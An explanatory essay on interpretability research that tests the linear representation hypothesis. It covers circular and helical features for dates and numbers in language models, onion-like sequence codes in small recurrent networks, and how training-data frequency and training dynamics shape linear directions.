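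One clear example is enough to establish the weak form. Lee and colleagues complain that this form is almost impossible to falsify, since a defender can always reply that a curved feature was not one of the "some". The weak form also gives no reason to expect the next feature to be linear. The strong form can be refuted by a single clear counterexample, and those that Lee and colleagues list include circles, spirals and nested magnitudes.

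### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Two unrelated one-dimensional features can also fill a plane, so a cloud of points in a plane is not enough evidence of such a feature. The researchers therefore call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, as dog breeds might be. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

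Four equally common points spaced evenly around a circle, such as points representing the seasons, are reducible. With the right axes, they are the four combinations of two independent yes-or-no features. Seven evenly spaced points cannot be split this way.

Because real activations fit these definitions only approximately, Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced around a circle, their band could hold at most two of them, giving a mixture index of 29%. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

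To find candidate curved features, they clustered the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. The penalty for using many directions at once encourages an autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar directions instead of two perpendicular ones. A circle should therefore appear as a cluster. They then rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone and plotted their principal components.

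Three of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 contained weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, respectively, each arranged in order around a circle. On a combination of the two scores, these clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers had already picked them out by eye, so the ranks show only that the scores agree with visual inspection. A different way of combining the scores ranked the months cluster 105th. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind.

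They next tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the weekday or month token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from those components to a circle. They then moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried points off the circle, the angle largely determined which day Mistral answered.

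The fitted map alone would be weak evidence for a weekday circle. Seven points span only six dimensions after centring, so a linear map from five dimensions could place them close to almost any arrangement, even one with the days in the wrong order. The map has much less freedom with twelve months. Other evidence supports the weekday circle. The circles also appeared in plots of the top two principal components, which do not use the order of the days, and phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell between the expected neighbours, as they should if the angle represents time.

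### Spirals for numbers

A circle cannot represent the size of a number, because it returns to its starting point. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a combination of a line and several circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

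where C is a fitted matrix. With a single period T, this is an ordinary spiral, or helix. The circle with period 10 keeps track of the last digit, and the period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. They chose most of the periods from a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, which had sharp peaks at 2, 5 and 10.

To test whether GPT-J uses the spiral, they ran it on a problem with the wrong number and replaced that number's activation with a fitted version of the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. The table gives the largest increase at any layer:

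| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Spiral | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The spiral did better than the principal components on addition and subtraction, although it has no more dimensions than they do. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. The principal components did better on division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations probably contain structure that the spiral does not capture.

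Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add two numbers by rotating their spirals, like the hand of a clock. This requires a nonlinear step, even though each coordinate of the spiral can be read out linearly. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, the network has to multiply coordinates of the two numbers or do something equivalent.

### Does the model compute with the month circle?

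In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. One would expect a model that can rotate circles to rotate the month circle halfway instead.

One study of month arithmetic used linear interventions to locate the starting month, the offset and the answer in the activations at the last token. Up to the input of the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could change the month and the offset separately with over 95% accuracy. Just after this MLP, the accuracy for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer became available. But a probe could not reliably find a circular representation of the answer until layers 22 to 25.

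They then swapped activations between tasks. Inserting the sum from "6+8=" into a month question made Llama answer February about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. Inserting the result of a month question into an addition prompt produced the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Llama often computed the correct sum even when it named the wrong month. For wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", the correct sum appeared in 63% of interventions.

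The addition relies on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but none with a period of 12. Feucht and colleagues could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours using directions fitted on plain addition, although they had to make the edit ten times its natural size.

These results are compatible with the earlier interventions by Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle at the token that names the day or month. Changing the day or month represented there will change the answer however the model does the arithmetic. The model seems to use the month circle to store the input and, in late layers, the answer, and to use other features for the addition.

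### Why the curves bend

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that the circles are not perfectly flat. They weave up and down along the third dimension, which earlier two-dimensional plots could not show.

They propose a way to relate such a curve to the concept it represents. They describe a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year with the number of days separating them. Suppose that representations have length one, and that the cosine similarity of two nearby values is a smooth function g of their squared distance d². The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which for small d is approximately

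−2g′(0) · d².

Every short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for a path of any length, however much the curve bends. Distances along the curve should be proportional to distances in the concept, even if straight-line distances are not.

Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest path between points along these links. For dates in a text-embedding model, path length had a correlation of 0.97 with the distance between dates around the year. GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century were almost perfectly in order, but path length did not match the number of years between them. The correlation was 0.99 when they instead measured time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came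 out. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after the number of years had failed to match, so it needs testing on another model.

Extra curvature can make a feature easier to read linearly. When an angle is represented as a circle in a plane, an affine readout explains 61% of the angle's variance. Adding the sine and cosine of twice the angle to the representation raises this to 76%, and also adding those of three times the angle raises it to 83%. The representation then spans six linear dimensions, though the feature's intrinsic dimension is still one.

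Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both the circle and the bends from word counts. Their theory covers word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. These approximately encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ),

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear near each other. If this value depends only on how many months separate two words, each row of the month table is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. The wave that repeats once a year produces the circle, and faster waves produce the bends. If co-occurrence decays exponentially over a distance of half a year, the second pair of waves has about 27% of the variance of the first.

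The circle of months does not depend on months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from a matrix of 25,000 words from Wikipedia, the months (excluding the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carried enough information to reconstruct it. The predicted shapes also appeared in large language models, although the proofs do not cover these models.

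*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. For celestial objects, the theory gives a sphere, which matches one that researchers had found in language models.

### Nested magnitudes in recurrent networks

All these curves have coordinates that an affine map can read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that lacks such coordinates. They trained GRUs, recurrent networks that keep a single state vector and update it after each symbol, to read and then repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn at random from 30 possible symbols. Even the smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

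The small networks seemed to store each symbol as a fixed vector and its position as the size of that vector. Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then stored as

1 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 1) + 0.01 · (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The first entry of (1.01, 0.1) is larger, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove the outer layers to reach the inner ones. A linear probe can identify the first symbol perfectly in this example, but if all eight sequences are equally likely, it can identify the second correctly at most 75% of the time.

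One study compared three explanations of how a network stores a sequence by editing its state to change particular symbols, then checking whether it repeated the intended sequence. The first edit assumes that each position has its own linear subspace, and the second assumes that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. The third adds the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled according to the position.

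| Units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled symbol vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The scaled edit also works on large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses the onion code. The evidence for the onion code comes from the small networks, where both linear edits fail. Linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes also fail to decode the state of the 64-unit networks, but a probe designed to remove one layer of the code at a time is about 98% accurate.

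The network may use the onion code because it has limited space. Giving each combination of 30 symbols and nine positions its own direction would take 270 directions in a space of 64 dimensions. The onion code needs only 30 directions, used at different scales.

### Do these features refute the hypothesis?

Those who want to keep the hypothesis can allow features to have several dimensions. In the version that Modell and colleagues state, the representation of an input is

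h = Σ ρ_f · v_f, summed over the features f that are present,

where ρ_f is the strength of feature f and v_f is a vector of length one in that feature's own subspace. In the one-dimensional case, v_f never changes. For a weekday, it moves around a circle. Features still combine by addition, and linear probes can still read their coordinates. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense and say that their title refers only to the number of dimensions. Linear tools also found the circles in the first place.

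This version may rule out too little. If a subspace can be any size, a single feature that fills the whole space satisfies the formula for any representation. Smith makes a similar point in the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, where he says people often rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. Knowing the subspace also does not reveal the curve inside it. This matters in practice because steering Llama's estimate of a mean in a straight line moved the activations off their curve and distorted the model's predictions.

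Requiring subspaces to be small and irreducible makes the hypothesis testable again. But the tests of irreducibility are purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not show whether the network treats the coordinates as one variable. The circular features do refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which claim should be called the linear representation hypothesis.

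Onion representations are harder to accommodate. They are linear in that the stored vector is a sum and one can edit it by adding a vector. But each symbol has the same direction at every position, and the length along that direction indicates position instead of strength. Giving each feature a larger subspace does not help, because all positions share the same subspace. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the network stores the features linearly, but they are not linearly accessible. Csordás and colleagues quote Chris Olah's view that "it's back to the drawing board" if representations are not mathematically linear.

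The code was the only solution in very small networks, while larger ones learned linear subspaces. It also suits a task in which the network always retrieves symbols in order. Csordás and colleagues accept these limits. They argue that language models also have far more features than dimensions and might face the same pressure to compress, but they did not test this on transformers. Their result refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks but is only weak evidence about large language models.

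### Frequency in the training data

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies when a relation such as "country to capital" becomes linear. It uses an affine map Ws + b to approximate how the model computes the object's representation in the last layer from the subject's representation s in a middle layer. To obtain W, it averages the model's derivatives over eight examples and rescales the result. The approximation therefore describes a map through many layers, not how to read a property from one layer.

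A relation's causality score is the share of cases in which using the map to edit the subject changes the model's answer to the intended one. Across factual relations, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject and 0.59 for that of the object.

Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The researchers had training checkpoints for the OLMo models, and each model's threshold was the same early and late in training. This suggests that exposure to the pairs matters more than the model's general ability.

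A model can complete a relation accurately even when a linear map approximates that relation poorly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

The study did not vary the frequencies experimentally, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between common and rare relations. The month experiment also shows that geometric structure can form without direct co-occurrence. Many other words depend on the season, but few are likely to help link a star to its constellation.

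### How linear directions develop during training

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) give a mathematical theory of training in *How are linear representations learned?* Suppose a network is given red and blue squares and circles. We can measure the direction from circles to squares among the red shapes and again among the blue ones. The cosine similarity α between these two directions is 1 if they are the same.

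The similarity affects whether a probe generalises. If a shape probe fitted to one colour has a 2% error rate on the other when α is 1, their approximation gives an error rate of 15% when α is 0.5 and 50% when α is 0, other things being equal.

For a simplified linear network, they derive the value of α at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ is the strength of the XOR of shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape itself, and ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. α reaches 1 if either ratio is zero, but only 0.33 if νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.25. A concept therefore gets a consistent direction when the inputs or the targets already encode it separately from the other concept.

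The theory also predicts that alignment improves with network depth and that the size of the initial weights limits how high α rises during training. Yang and colleagues prove that in wide nonlinear networks, alignment is weaker after the activation function than before it. They report the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the nonlinearities made linear probes generalise better.

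The exact solutions assume two binary concepts, a symmetrical dataset and a final layer that is always optimal for the current features. They explain how a direction becomes consistent across contexts, but they do not cover features with many values, such as months.

### Why middle layers look more linear than the last

Theories that derive linear structure from the next-token objective apply only to the last layer, but a survey by Lee and colleagues finds that experiments usually report the clearest linear features in middle layers. Probes and steering for sentiment work best around the middle of the network and get worse towards the end. In a study of six properties, including truthfulness and refusal, both methods worked best at layer 15 of 28. The survey lists this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

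The theorems and the experiments may concern different features. The theorems cover concepts that distinguish one possible next token from another, whereas a text's sentiment or truthfulness may matter little for the next token. A model could discard such information before the last layer, and a linear probe there would then be less accurate even though no feature had become nonlinear. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes at each layer would help distinguish lost information from information encoded nonlinearly.

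The most linear layer is not necessarily the best one for steering, because an edit in the middle of the network can influence many later layers, while an edit at the end can influence almost none.

Lee and colleagues observe that reports of nonlinear features come most often from the last layer, and count the number spiral among these. But Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the spiral from the output of the first layer onwards, so the spiral is not evidence that nonlinear features are concentrated at the end of the network.
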